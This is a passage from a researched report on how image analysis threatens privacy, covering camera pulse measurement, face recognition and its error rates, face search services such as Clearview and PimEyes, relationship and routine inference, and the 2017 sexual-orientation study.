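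The largest of these tests comes from Google. Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, tested their system on 185,970 face videos from 205 people who had agreed to take part. In the everyday part of the study, the phone's front camera recorded eight seconds whenever a participant unlocked it. The system produced a reading for 78% of clips in the laboratory but only 43% in daily life, where the results also depended on skin tone:

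| Skin tone | Clips with a reading | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest group | 58% | 5.0% |
| Medium group | 45% | 5.1% |
| Darkest group | 25% | 7.8% |

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light, so darker skin returns a weaker signal to the camera. Liao and colleagues describe their system as equitable because the error for each skin-tone group met their preset target. But the errors cover only clips where the system gave a reading, and it gave one less than half as often for the darkest group as for the lightest.

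Other recent work points to the same weaknesses. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* (2026) limited its webcam experiment to white participants because of poor accuracy on darker skin, and still lost 55 of 149 people to poor video and careless answers. *SkinMap* (2025) reports that software using skin from the whole body gives better results during talking and head turns, and high accuracy across diverse skin tones.

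Measuring pulse from a single clip downloaded from a social network is harder than in most of these studies, because compression weakens the small colour changes. One reading also reveals little, since heart rate varies with exercise and stress. Resting heart rate over days or weeks reveals more about a person's health. Liao and colleagues estimated it to within five beats per minute of a wearable tracker on average, but they needed at least 20 valid readings a day. A stranger couldn't get that many from a few posted videos, though an app with constant access to the camera could.

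## Matching faces to names across the web, from 2014

The face recognizers of the early 2010s, including the one Acquisti and colleagues ran on dating profiles, often failed when people turned their heads, aged or stood in shadow. Networks trained on millions of faces fixed much of this within a few years. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about tests run by the US standards institute NIST, Grother (2026) gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two commercial algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. One gave the pictures a similarity score so low that 48% of pairs of strangers would have scored at least as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched the pictures with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

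### How a face recognizer works

Most current systems follow the same steps:

1. **Detection.** Software finds each face in the picture and cuts it out.
2. **Alignment.** It shifts, scales and often rotates the cut-out so that the eyes and mouth are roughly where the network expects them.
3. **Embedding.** A neural network computes an embedding of the cut-out.
4. **Distance.** The system measures how far this embedding is from that of another face.
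5. **Threshold.** If the distance is below a chosen limit, the system reports a match.

In DeepFace, presented in 2014, Facebook researchers focused mostly on the second step. They fitted each face to a general 3D model of a head to correct for the viewing angle. They trained a network to tell about four thousand people apart, then used the numbers it computed for each face to compare people who weren't in the training data. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test with pairs of news photos, DeepFace correctly classified 97.35% of pairs as showing the same person or two different people.

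That training was indirect, because nothing in it required the internal numbers to work for new faces. At Google, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained the embedding itself. Their network produces 128 numbers per face, scaled so that the list has length 1. It learns from three pictures at a time: an anchor a, a second picture p of the same person, and a picture n of somebody else. The anchor should be closer to p than to n, by at least a margin α:

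‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

Here f(x) is the embedding of picture x, and the double bars with the square stand for squared distance. The triplet loss adds up how far each triplet falls short of this rule, and training tries to make the total as small as possible:

L = Σ max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

The researchers set α to 0.2. Suppose the two pictures of the same person are 0.5 apart and the stranger is 0.6 from the anchor. The stranger is farther away, but by less than 0.2, so the triplet adds 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1 to the loss, and training adjusts the network to move the stranger away or bring the matching pictures closer together. If the stranger were 0.7 or more from the anchor, the triplet would add nothing.

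Most random strangers look so different from the anchor that their triplets add nothing to training, even at the start. The researchers therefore looked for similar-looking strangers within each batch of about 1,800 pictures. Always choosing the most similar one could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. They avoided this by choosing strangers whose pictures were farther from the anchor than the matching picture, but by less than the margin.

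FaceNet, trained on 100 to 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people, reached 99.63% accuracy on the test where DeepFace had scored 97.35%. It represents each face as a vector of length 1 and compares faces by the squared distance between their vectors. In an example with changing light and head angles, a squared-distance threshold of 1.1 correctly separated all the pairs. Squared distance between such vectors equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.45.

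Each FaceNet embedding also takes up only 128 bytes, so the embeddings of 12 million people would fit into about 1.5 gigabytes, less than the storage of a cheap phone.

### One comparison or twelve million

A phone that unlocks when it detects its owner's face performs verification, which means checking one claimed identity, by comparing the face in front of the camera with the one on file. Grother quotes Apple's estimate that a random stranger would have about a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking somebody's phone.

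A search has no claimed identity to check, so the system compares the unknown face with everyone in the gallery, and false matches add up. If m is the false match rate of a single comparison and N is the number of people in the gallery, the chance that a search for someone who isn't there returns at least one false match is

1 − (1 − m)^N

At Apple's false match rate of one in a million, a search of a gallery of 12 million produces an average of 12 false matches, and the chance of at least one is 99.9994%. Reducing that chance to 0.3%, a level NIST has used in its tests, would require a false match rate of about one in four billion. The operator therefore has to set a much stricter threshold than a phone maker, which means missing more true matches.

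Even a small gallery can produce regular false alarms when many people walk past the camera. Grother's example is a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, again at one false match per million comparisons. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, which makes about five false alarms a day if 10,000 people visit. The formula doesn't hold for every product, because with some algorithms, Grother notes, the chance of a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

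Police searches often have no similarity threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however weak the similarity. If the person isn't in the gallery, the list contains only innocent people, and only the officer who reviews it can prevent a false match.

### What NIST's tests show

NIST runs its tests on collections of official photos that developers cannot see. The largest gallery has one police mugshot for each of 12 million people, according to NIST (2021). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that its newest algorithm ranked first on this gallery. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in a test that searches visa portraits for matches to border photos. The announcement contains no actual error rates.

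Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* summarizes NIST's March 2023 error rates for different kinds of photos. The table shows how often a search missed someone who was in the gallery, with thresholds that let 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery return a false match. The second column of results is for Neurotechnology's own algorithm, which the company ranked in the top 4% of entries for mugshots.

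| Photo used for the search | Gallery | Best algorithm | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.65% |
| Mugshot, 12 or more years later | 3 million | 0.20% | 2.86% |
| Cheap webcam | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 1.82% |
| Border photo, 10 or more years later | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 6.82% |
| Immigration kiosk, face tilted down | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 24.12% |
| Side view | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 16.00% |

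**Image quality.** The best algorithm missed about 50 times as many people in side views as in frontal mugshots. On kiosk photos, another highly ranked algorithm missed five times as many people as the best one. These figures are more than three years old, and algorithms have since improved on difficult angles. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other photos of himself. In the 2026 version of this test, searches with a full side view from 2014 and a 2021 driving licence photo put the right portrait first with a high score. The test covers only one man's face, and searches with a few of his photos still failed.

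A face only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high similarity scores with strangers, so a low-resolution surveillance picture may match the wrong person instead of returning no result.

Adults between 30 and 60 are the easiest to recognize after many years, while teenagers' faces change much faster. One algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million border photos for people who had been photographed as young teenagers, using new photos taken ten years later. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Other algorithms did much better, according to Grother.

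False match rates vary much more between demographic groups than miss rates usually do. NIST found in 2019 that false matches were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young, and Grother reports that most algorithms submitted since still show such differences. With one algorithm at a fixed threshold, the chance of a false match between two men aged 20 to 35 was 1 in 24,000 if both were Polish, 1 in 1,550 if both were Ghanaian, and about 1 in 1,600 if both were Vietnamese. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data explains at least part of the gap.

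Most false matches occur between people of the same sex and similar origin, so the number of false matches also depends on who is in the gallery. In another of Grother's calculations, a gallery contains 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If police search for 1,000 innocent people from each group, they can expect about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger one.

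### Search engines for faces

The web has pictures of far more people than government photo records do, often next to their names. FindFace, which the Russian company NTechLab launched in 2016, let anyone search for a face among the profiles of VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The photographer Egor Tsvetkov took pictures of strangers on the St Petersburg metro and used it to find many of their profiles. Other users identified women who had appeared in pornography and harassed them. NTechLab closed the public version in 2018 and concentrated on selling to governments and businesses.

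Clearview AI, an American company, collected faces from across the web, including social networks whose terms of use forbid this. It had about three billion pictures and sold searches to hundreds of police forces when the *New York Times* made it widely known in January 2020. By June 2026 its collection had reached 60 billion faces, according to the headline of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on Clearview and its competitor PimEyes. At FaceNet's 128 bytes per face, the embeddings for 60 billion faces would take up about 7.7 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive.

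NIST's largest gallery is 5,000 times smaller than a database of 60 billion faces, so its results can't show how often a search of that database returns a stranger. Many of those pictures show the same people, so the number of lookalikes grows more slowly than the number of pictures. A web search also returns the page where each picture appeared, which helps an investigator check the result but also lets them learn much more about the person.

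According to Grother, Clearview uses a similarity threshold. If a search finds nobody above it, the investigator can lower it and look at weaker candidates. That makes the tool more useful for finding leads, but it also removes the stricter setting's protection against false matches in exactly the searches where the right person may not be in the database.

US immigration enforcement is a Clearview customer. In July 2026, *clearview*, a collection of Techdirt articles by Cushing and Masnick, described a leaked document that listed face recognition apps among the tools available to immigration enforcement officials.

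PimEyes sells face searches to the public. A subscriber uploads a photo of a face and gets pictures of similar faces from the open web, with links to the pages. The company says people should search only for themselves, but a photo of a stranger works just as well. PimEyes does not search social networks, but a staff page, a wedding photographer's website or a report on a charity run can be enough to link a face to a name. Grother also lists Eyematch.ai and Lenso.ai, so closing one service would not end public face search.

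The woman with the birthday cake would be harder to find this way, since her face isn't in the picture. If she later posts a selfie to the baking forum under the same pseudonym, one match with a photo on her employer's website could link her name to everything she has posted on the forum, including the kitchen picture.

### Smart glasses

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined such a search with Meta's camera glasses. Their system, I-XRAY, sent video from the glasses to a computer, where software picked out faces and looked them up with PimEyes. A language model searched the resulting web pages for a name, and public databases supplied details such as an address. In their demonstration video, the students greet strangers by name and pretend to know them. They did not release the software or measure how often it failed or named the wrong person.

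The main change since Acquisti's campus experiment was that identifying people took less effort. Nguyen and Ardayfio used glasses that look almost ordinary and somebody else's search engine, so they did not need a gallery of their own.

Meta has worked on its own version. On 4 June 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that WIRED had found code for a feature called NameTag in the app that Meta's glasses use. The feature did not appear to be switched on, though Meta had added its main components as early as January. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta removed the code, which had been on 50 million phones, a day after WIRED's discovery. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses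 app* (Miller, 2026) also reported the removal.

Meta could put the code back, and removing it doesn't affect systems like I-XRAY, which need only the video. A small light on the glasses is supposed to warn people when the camera is recording, but Horne mentions that some owners have physically disabled it.

### Recognition without a visible face

People recognize a friend from behind by hair, build, posture or a familiar coat. In 2015, Ning Zhang and colleagues at Berkeley and Facebook built PIPER, a system that combined such cues. It had 107 recognizers, each trained on one part of the body in one kind of pose, plus one for the whole body and DeepFace for the face. PIPER added up their scores, so a recognizer for the back of the head could contribute when the face was hidden.

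The researchers tested PIPER on Flickr albums in which only about half of the pictures of people showed a frontal face. It picked the right person out of 581 in 83% of cases, compared with 47% for DeepFace alone. Pictures of the same person often came from the same album and day, so much of PIPER's advantage came from being able to rely on clothes. The same year, Seong Joon Oh and colleagues tested a slightly better system of their own. Its accuracy fell from 87% on the original test to 47% when the pictures came from different days on which people looked different.

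In *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016), Oh and colleagues blurred people's heads or covered them with black or white boxes. Their system still recognized people far more often than chance, even with only a few labelled pictures of each person. It did especially well on pictures from the same event, where clothes stayed the same. However, it only had to choose among a few hundred known people, which is similar to searching a friend list and much easier than searching the web.

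Commercial systems now use the same cues to follow a person from camera to camera. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported on Track, a tool from Veritone that searches video for people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. American police can use it where local law restricts face recognition. Track does not provide names, but police who follow someone across many cameras may find footage of that person showing a ticket or getting into a car with a visible number plate.

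Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. A typical system separates the walker from the background in each frame, computes one embedding from the series of outlines, and compares it with others, much as a face recognizer would. The Chinese company Watrix said in 2018 that its system could recognize people from 50 metres away, even from behind, with 94% accuracy. That figure is the company's own, and gait systems generally do much worse outdoors than in laboratories because bags, coats, shoes and camera angles change the outline. The US intelligence research agency IARPA has funded systems that combine face, body shape and gait to identify people in video shot from long distances or from drones, where a face may cover only a few pixels.

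Bodies, clothes and gait are less useful than face search to a private individual trying to identify someone from one holiday photo. Clothes change daily, and no public gallery links people's walks to their names. Bodies and clothes reveal more to someone who already has many pictures of the same people, such as a social network, a shop with cameras or the police.

### Wrong matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a face search matched a blurry surveillance picture to his old driving licence photo. He was innocent. A year earlier, Nijeer Parks had spent ten days in jail in New Jersey because of a similar error. By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition were known, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, which covered a new lawsuit.

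This count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many mistakes never became public. In these cases, the search software produced a candidate, as it is designed to do, and the failure came when police treated that candidate as a suspect without enough other evidence.

Human review is a weak safeguard against lookalikes. In 2015, David White and colleagues showed people a photo and asked them to find the same person in a list of candidates from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors in more than half of the cases with adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Searching millions of faces makes the task harder than an ordinary comparison because the software selects the strangers who look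 most like the person in the photo. As the software improves, the wrong candidates may look more convincing.

Most false matches have less serious consequences than an arrest. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to warn its staff about suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. In December 2023, it banned the company from using the technology for surveillance purposes for five years.

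Even excellent software will make some errors. When it compares identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of the US population, the score is usually well above the threshold for a match. Grother adds that people may be better than software at telling twins apart if the pictures are good enough to show a small scar or mole.

### Laws on scraping and face data

The most consequential American law has been Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face and lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its name suggestions, and in 2021 it shut the feature down and deleted more than a billion face templates. In a 2022 settlement with civil rights groups, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the US,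 but it could still sell to police outside Illinois.

A second settlement was supposed to compensate the people in Clearview's gallery. Because the company couldn't afford a large payment, the deal offered them a share worth 23% of the company instead of cash. A federal appeals court threw it out in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* explains that people outside Illinois would have received comparatively "meager" benefits, and that a representative of the nationwide group should have agreed before the lower court approved the deal. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the judges also thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big future payment. The case now goes back to the lower court, and the people in the gallery have received nothing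 from it.

In Europe, general data protection law already covered the scraping of faces. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no European office and disputes these authorities' jurisdiction. Vlačihová concludes that the case tests Europe's means of enforcement, and that the test is not going well so far.

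The UK's dispute with Clearview is about the same question. Its data protection regulator fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. One tribunal overturned the decision because Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026, where the campaign group Privacy International argued that serving foreign police gives no exemption. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The first argument matters because UK law applies to foreign companies that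 monitor the behaviour of people in the UK.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers building these databases, while searching an existing one falls mainly under data protection law, with separate limits on live face recognition by police.

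The AI Act applies mainly to systems that companies offer in the EU or whose results people use there. An American company that scrapes photos of Europeans' faces but sells searches only to American police may therefore fall outside it.

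## Recognising relationships and daily routines, from 2015

A face match identifies a person in a picture. A picture of two people often also contains evidence of how they are related, and a long series of pictures can show a person's routine. The coincidences that Crandall's team counted on Flickr suggested that two people knew each other, but did not show whether they were spouses or colleagues. From about 2015, image classifiers were good enough for researchers to work on such questions.

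### Cues between two people

Suppose the woman from the baking forum also posts a picture of her birthday party, in which an older man has his arm round her shoulder. Software first draws a box around each person. The gap between the boxes, compared with their size, gives a rough idea of how close together the two people stand. Other networks estimate their ages and recognize postures such as a hug or held hands. An age gap of thirty years makes father and daughter more likely, while matching shirts would suggest a shared team or employer. The setting is also evidence, since a birthday cake makes a business meeting unlikely.

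An album, unlike a single photo, shows who appears repeatedly. Software can compute an embedding for every face and group faces with similar embeddings, so that each group represents one person, even if nobody has named them. *All the people around me* (2017) applied this method to pictures from a wearable camera. For *PhotoBench* (2026), a test of photo search on real albums, software grouped the faces in each album, and human experts then gave the recurring people plausible roles, such as spouse or colleague, based on who appeared together. A man who appears at breakfast, on holidays and at funerals is more likely to be the owner's husband than one who appears just as often but always in the office.

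### Two datasets from 2017

To train and test such systems, researchers needed pictures with labelled relationships. Sun, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *A Domain Based Approach to Social Relation Recognition*, labelled 26,915 pairs of people in PIPA, the collection of Flickr albums on which Ning Zhang's team had tested PIPER. They followed a theory by the psychologist Daphne Bugental, which divides social life into five domains:

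| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attachment | parent and child |
| Reciprocity | friends, siblings |
| Mating | lovers, spouses |
| Hierarchical power | teacher and student, leader and subordinate |
| Coalitional groups | colleagues, band members |

Within these domains, the researchers kept 16 relationships after dropping four that were too rare or caused too much disagreement. Five annotators from Asia, Africa, Europe and America could give each pair up to three labels. All five gave exactly the same answer for 42% of pairs, and at least three did so for 82.6%. The researchers used only the pairs on which at least three agreed. In one excluded picture, two men could plausibly have been friends, colleagues, boss and employee, or trainer and trainee.

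The researchers' best system first recognized attributes such as age, clothing, closeness and activity, then combined them in a simple classifier. It chose the right relationship out of 16 for 57.2% of pairs and the right domain out of five for 67.8%. A network that learned directly from the pictures got only 46.2% of relationships right. Activity and clothing were the most useful single cues, ahead of age and gender, but they also caused errors. For example, when using clothing alone, the system classified a couple in matching outfits as colleagues. When the researchers left one relationship out of the training data, the system assigned it to the right domain 33.3% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The system had apparently learned much more about how particular relationships look in photos than about what relationships in the same domain have in common.

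Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced the second dataset, People in Social Context (PISC), in *Dual-Glance Model for Deciphering Social Relationships* (2017). It contains 22,670 pictures and 76,568 labelled pairs of people. The six labels are friends, family, couple, professional, commercial (such as a salesman and a customer) and no relation. Five paid online workers judged each picture, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs on which the workers split two, two and one.

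Their model takes two glances at each picture:

1. The first glance uses three crops, one of each person and one of the area that contains both, along with the position and size of the boxes. A network turns these into a score for each relationship.
2. The second glance covers other regions of the picture that probably contain objects. The model gives each region a weight between 0 and 1, which depends partly on what it found in the first glance, and computes a second set of scores.
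3. The model adds the two sets, giving the second a fixed weight, and converts the total score S for each relationship r into a probability:

p(r) = exp(S_r) / Σ exp(S)

For example, suppose that after the first glance "friends" has a score of 2, "couple" has 1.5 and the other four labels have 0. The probabilities are then 47% for friends and 28% for a couple. If the second glance finds a wedding cake and raises the score for "couple" by 1.5, the probabilities become 23% for friends and 64% for a couple.

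Li and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the model ranks true examples of each relationship above other pairs. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 17 on their test with six relationships. A model that used only the positions of the boxes scored 28.8. The first glance alone scored 56.9, and both glances scored 63.2. The full model found 76.3% of the couples but only 35.4% of the friends, perhaps because friendship has no typical clothing, age gap or place.

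A year later, the same team used the workers' disagreements in training. In *Visual Social Relationship Recognition* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2018), they trained a model on the share of workers who chose each relationship. If four out of five workers had chosen "friends", the target for "friends" was 80% instead of 100%. This change, together with adding some of the ambiguous pairs that the team had previously left out, raised mAP from 65.2 to 68.3 on a test with five relationships. The researchers argue that the minority answers are "not necessarily wrong", and these answers evidently contained information.

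They also report that individual answers matched the majority in 74.1% to 92.6% of cases, depending on the relationship. These figures make the task look easier than it is because they exclude pairs on which fewer than 60% of the workers agreed.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Later systems needed less training on relationships, and *SocialGPT* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used no relationship labels for training. Its software described every object and person in a picture in words, including people's ages and genders. A language model turned the descriptions into a short story, and a second step asked a language model how two of the people in the story were related. This method scored slightly higher on PIPA than the best system trained on relationship labels, which had reached 65.3% in 2023. GPT-4V scored 59.7% when shown the picture and asked directly.

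In *SocialFusion*, Tahboub, Shi and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image network to a small language model and trained the combination on five social tasks at once, including PISC. They also found that the usual training of VLMs makes their vision encoders worse at most of these tasks. Large VLMs still do well, however. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) asked four of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, about 1,109 pairs from PISC.

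| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2017 | PIPA, 16 relationships | 57.2% accuracy |
| *SocialGPT*, 2024, no training | PIPA, 16 relationships | 66.7% accuracy |
| *SocialGPT*, 2024, instructions tuned on labelled examples | PIPA, 16 relationships | 69.2% accuracy |
| Li and colleagues, 2017 | PISC, 6 relationships | 63.2 mAP |
| Tahboub and colleagues, 2025 | PISC, 6 relationships | 88.5 mAP |
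| Four VLMs tested by Jin and colleagues, 2026 | PISC, 6 relationships | 67.5% to 73.1% accuracy |

The mAP scores cannot be compared with the accuracy figures. In the sample that Jin and colleagues used, 397 pairs had the label "professional", so always giving that answer would have scored 35.8%. The best VLM scored twice that, close to the rate at which individual workers agreed with the majority on the hardest relationships. However, PISC has been public since 2017, so its pictures or labels may have been in the models' training data.

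Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model recognises rare relationships. Only 37 of the 1,109 pairs were couples. If a model mistook 5% of the other pairs for couples, it would mislabel about 54 pairs, more than the number of real couples.

### Strangers' guesses as the right answer

In PIPA and PISC, the "correct" relationship is the one that most annotators guessed, and neither dataset contains answers from the people in the pictures. If most annotators took two married women for friends, a model that answers "couple" is marked wrong. Accuracy on these datasets therefore measures how well a model predicts the annotators' guesses, and it is unknown how often those guesses are right.

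Such impressions probably follow stereotypes. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier system with an explicit rule that a man and a woman of similar age who appear together are spouses. A network can learn much the same rule from labels.

The best evidence that annotators fill gaps this way comes from gender labels. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image collections, found that annotators labelled people's gender even when the person was tiny or had no detectable face. They seemed to rely on the scene and to choose "male" when in doubt, especially on outdoor sports fields and in parks. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), annotators could answer "unsure", and 26.6% of people were labelled that way. Annotators disagreed most often about children, people with hidden faces and people who didn't fit stereotypes, such as women with short hair. If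 annotators guess gender from the surroundings, they may well do the same with relationships, which are harder to see.

Language models can add further stereotypes. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) describes a conversation between spouses that Llama 2 classified as romantic when one speaker had a man's name and the other a woman's, but not when both names had the same gender. The test used only text, but *SocialGPT* also gives its language model text that mentions people's genders, so it could make the same error. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models on generated pictures that differed only in the person's gender and skin tone. The models' answers about occupation varied with gender, and their answers about social status varied with race. A model with this bias might mistake a female manager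 for her employee's assistant.

Even a correct label leaves out most of a relationship. "Professional" covers both a friendly team and an employee who is afraid of her boss. *PIVOTSBench* (2026) instead has models rate relationships on six scales, with separate ratings for how each person sees the other, but it also gives them video and the conversation.

Photographers ask people to move closer together and smile, which creates some of the cues that these systems use. Divorced parents who pose with their daughter at her graduation may therefore look like a couple. The PISC team found many of its pictures by searching for words such as "co-worker" and "friends", which favours pictures that illustrate those words well. It also left out crowds and tested only pairs on which most workers agreed, so accuracy on ordinary snapshots is probably lower.

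### Finding what repeats

A routine takes many pictures to establish, but each of them can be unremarkable. The basic method has three steps:

1. A classifier names the activity in each picture, such as cooking or driving.
2. Software groups the pictures by hour, weekday and place. It can take the place from coordinates or from similar backgrounds.
3. It counts which combinations recur. If nine out of ten pictures from Tuesday evenings show a swimming pool, the person will probably be there next Tuesday too.

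Wearable cameras are well suited to recording daily routines because they take pictures automatically, including of moments nobody would choose to photograph. In *Predicting Daily Activities From Egocentric Images Using Deep Learning* (Castro, Thomaz and colleagues, 2015), one person wore a phone around the neck for 26 weeks. The phone took a picture every one to five minutes, and the wearer sorted 40,103 of the pictures into 19 activities. The researchers trained a network on most of these, then combined its output with the time, the weekday and the overall colours of each picture to predict the activity.

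The system named the right activity for 83.07% of the test pictures. Always answering "working" would have been right for 34.24%. The wearer's routine was so regular that the time and weekday alone were enough to predict the activity in 52.5% of the pictures.

Common activities raised the overall figure. Accuracy was 65.87% when every activity counted equally. The system recognized 97% of driving pictures and 95% of working pictures, but only 20% of chores and 17% of chats. The way the researchers chose test pictures may also have raised the figure. They split the pictures within each activity and don't mention keeping whole days apart, so the test could include pictures taken a minute after nearly identical training pictures. The wearer also removed about 20% of each day's pictures because they were private or unusable, so the results don't cover some of the most sensitive moments.

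Castro's method depends on somebody labelling thousands of pictures. *Unsupervised routine discovery in egocentric photo-streams* (Talavera, Petkov and Radeva, 2019) describes a method that needs no activity labels. It looks for days that differ from a person's other days and treats the rest as routine. It sorted 72 days from five people into routine and non-routine with 76% accuracy. With only about 14 days per person, each weekday occurred about twice, which is too few times to establish a weekly habit.

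Longer recordings have since become available. *EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded six people who lived together for a week and wore camera glasses for about eight hours a day. *EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 301 hours of video from 20 people, recorded over periods of 20 to 120 days, and 1,443 multiple-choice questions about it. Some are about habits, others about details such as where the wearer last saw an object. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models tested, averaged 71.8% across all question types, though newer models may do better. People averaged 94.2%, and guessing would average 25%.

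The models did best on the group of questions that includes habits and personality. Chen and colleagues explain that evidence of a habit appears in many places, so a model can miss some of it and still answer correctly, while a question about one event may depend on a few seconds of video. A model that retains details poorly can therefore still learn somebody's routine. But the score may not carry over to unedited recordings, because the researchers removed very monotonous footage and most routines are largely monotonous.

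Few people record their whole day, and social media posts are a much patchier record. A person who posts from the gym once a month may go daily or only monthly. Still, *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) warns that cues that look harmless in single posts can together expose a person's home, workplace or routine.

### People in other people's pictures

The wearer in Castro's study could delete any picture before the researchers used it. The wearer's family appears to have had no such control, although "family" was the second most common label, with 8,267 pictures. Album owners in *PhotoBench* could flag sensitive pictures, but the friends and colleagues in the albums depended on the owners' judgement and the experts' screening. *EgoMonth* gave bystanders more protection by blurring their faces.

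Outside research, nobody screens the pictures people share. *More than Meets the Eye* (2025) cites a figure of 14 billion images shared each day on social networks and messengers. Many of them show friends and family, so someone who never posts anything can still appear regularly. If each of 150 acquaintances has a 2% chance of posting a picture of that person in a given year, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. The volunteers in Stone's 2008 study had already exposed thousands of their friends this way.

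Her own restraint does little to limit what these pictures reveal. Her friends' albums contain evidence of a relationship if she stands next to the same man at every party, and part of her routine if she appears in a friend's pictures from the climbing hall every Thursday. Software can group pictures of her face across the albums it can access without knowing who she is. A single caption or name tag from any of her friends then identifies the whole group, so removing a tag from one picture doesn't help if another still has one.

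Children have little say in which pictures of them appear online, since their parents often start posting before they can talk. A large age difference is one of the clearer cues for a relationship, so a picture of a child with an adult often reveals a family tie. Children's faces change quickly as they grow up, which offers some protection from being recognised. But parents who post a picture on every birthday probably undo much of that protection, because software can link each picture to the one taken a year earlier and so connect a named baby to an unnamed teenager.

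*BLINDSPOT* (2025) points out that bystanders usually have no direct way to tell somebody else's camera what they want. An earlier system, Cardea, let people register their preferences in advance, but it used face recognition to apply them, so anyone who wanted to stay out of pictures first had to add their face to a central database. BLINDSPOT needs no face recognition and lets bystanders signal the camera to blur them, but it works only if the photographer's device runs the software.

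## Predicting sexual orientation, politics and health from faces, from 2017

Datasets of labelled relationships treat strangers' guesses as correct. Dating sites offer better labels because members state their own gender and the gender they want to meet. In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University used dating profiles to test whether software can infer sexual orientation from a face. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, 2018) recounts that *The Economist* put the study on its cover and that two large gay rights organisations called it "junk science". The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the study in 2018.

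### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 pictures from public profiles on a US dating site. The people in them were white, and half of them were looking for partners of their own gender. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis, rebuilt the system and describes how it works:

1. VGGFace, a network trained to tell 2,622 celebrities apart, computes an embedding of 4,096 numbers from the cropped face. Nobody had trained it on sexual orientation.
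2. A standard statistical method compresses these into 500 numbers, x₁ to x₅₀₀.
3. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns a weight w for each number and computes a probability that the person is gay:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀))

The researchers trained separate classifiers for men and women and tested them on people left out of the training. They reported AUC, here the share of gay–straight pairs in which the gay person got the higher score. With one picture per person, the classifiers ranked 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women correctly. With five pictures each, the figures rose to 91% and 83%, because combining pictures cancels out some of the variation in lighting and expression. People who judged the same pictures scored 61% for men and 54% for women, but unlike the classifiers, they had not been trained on thousands of labelled pictures from the same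 site.

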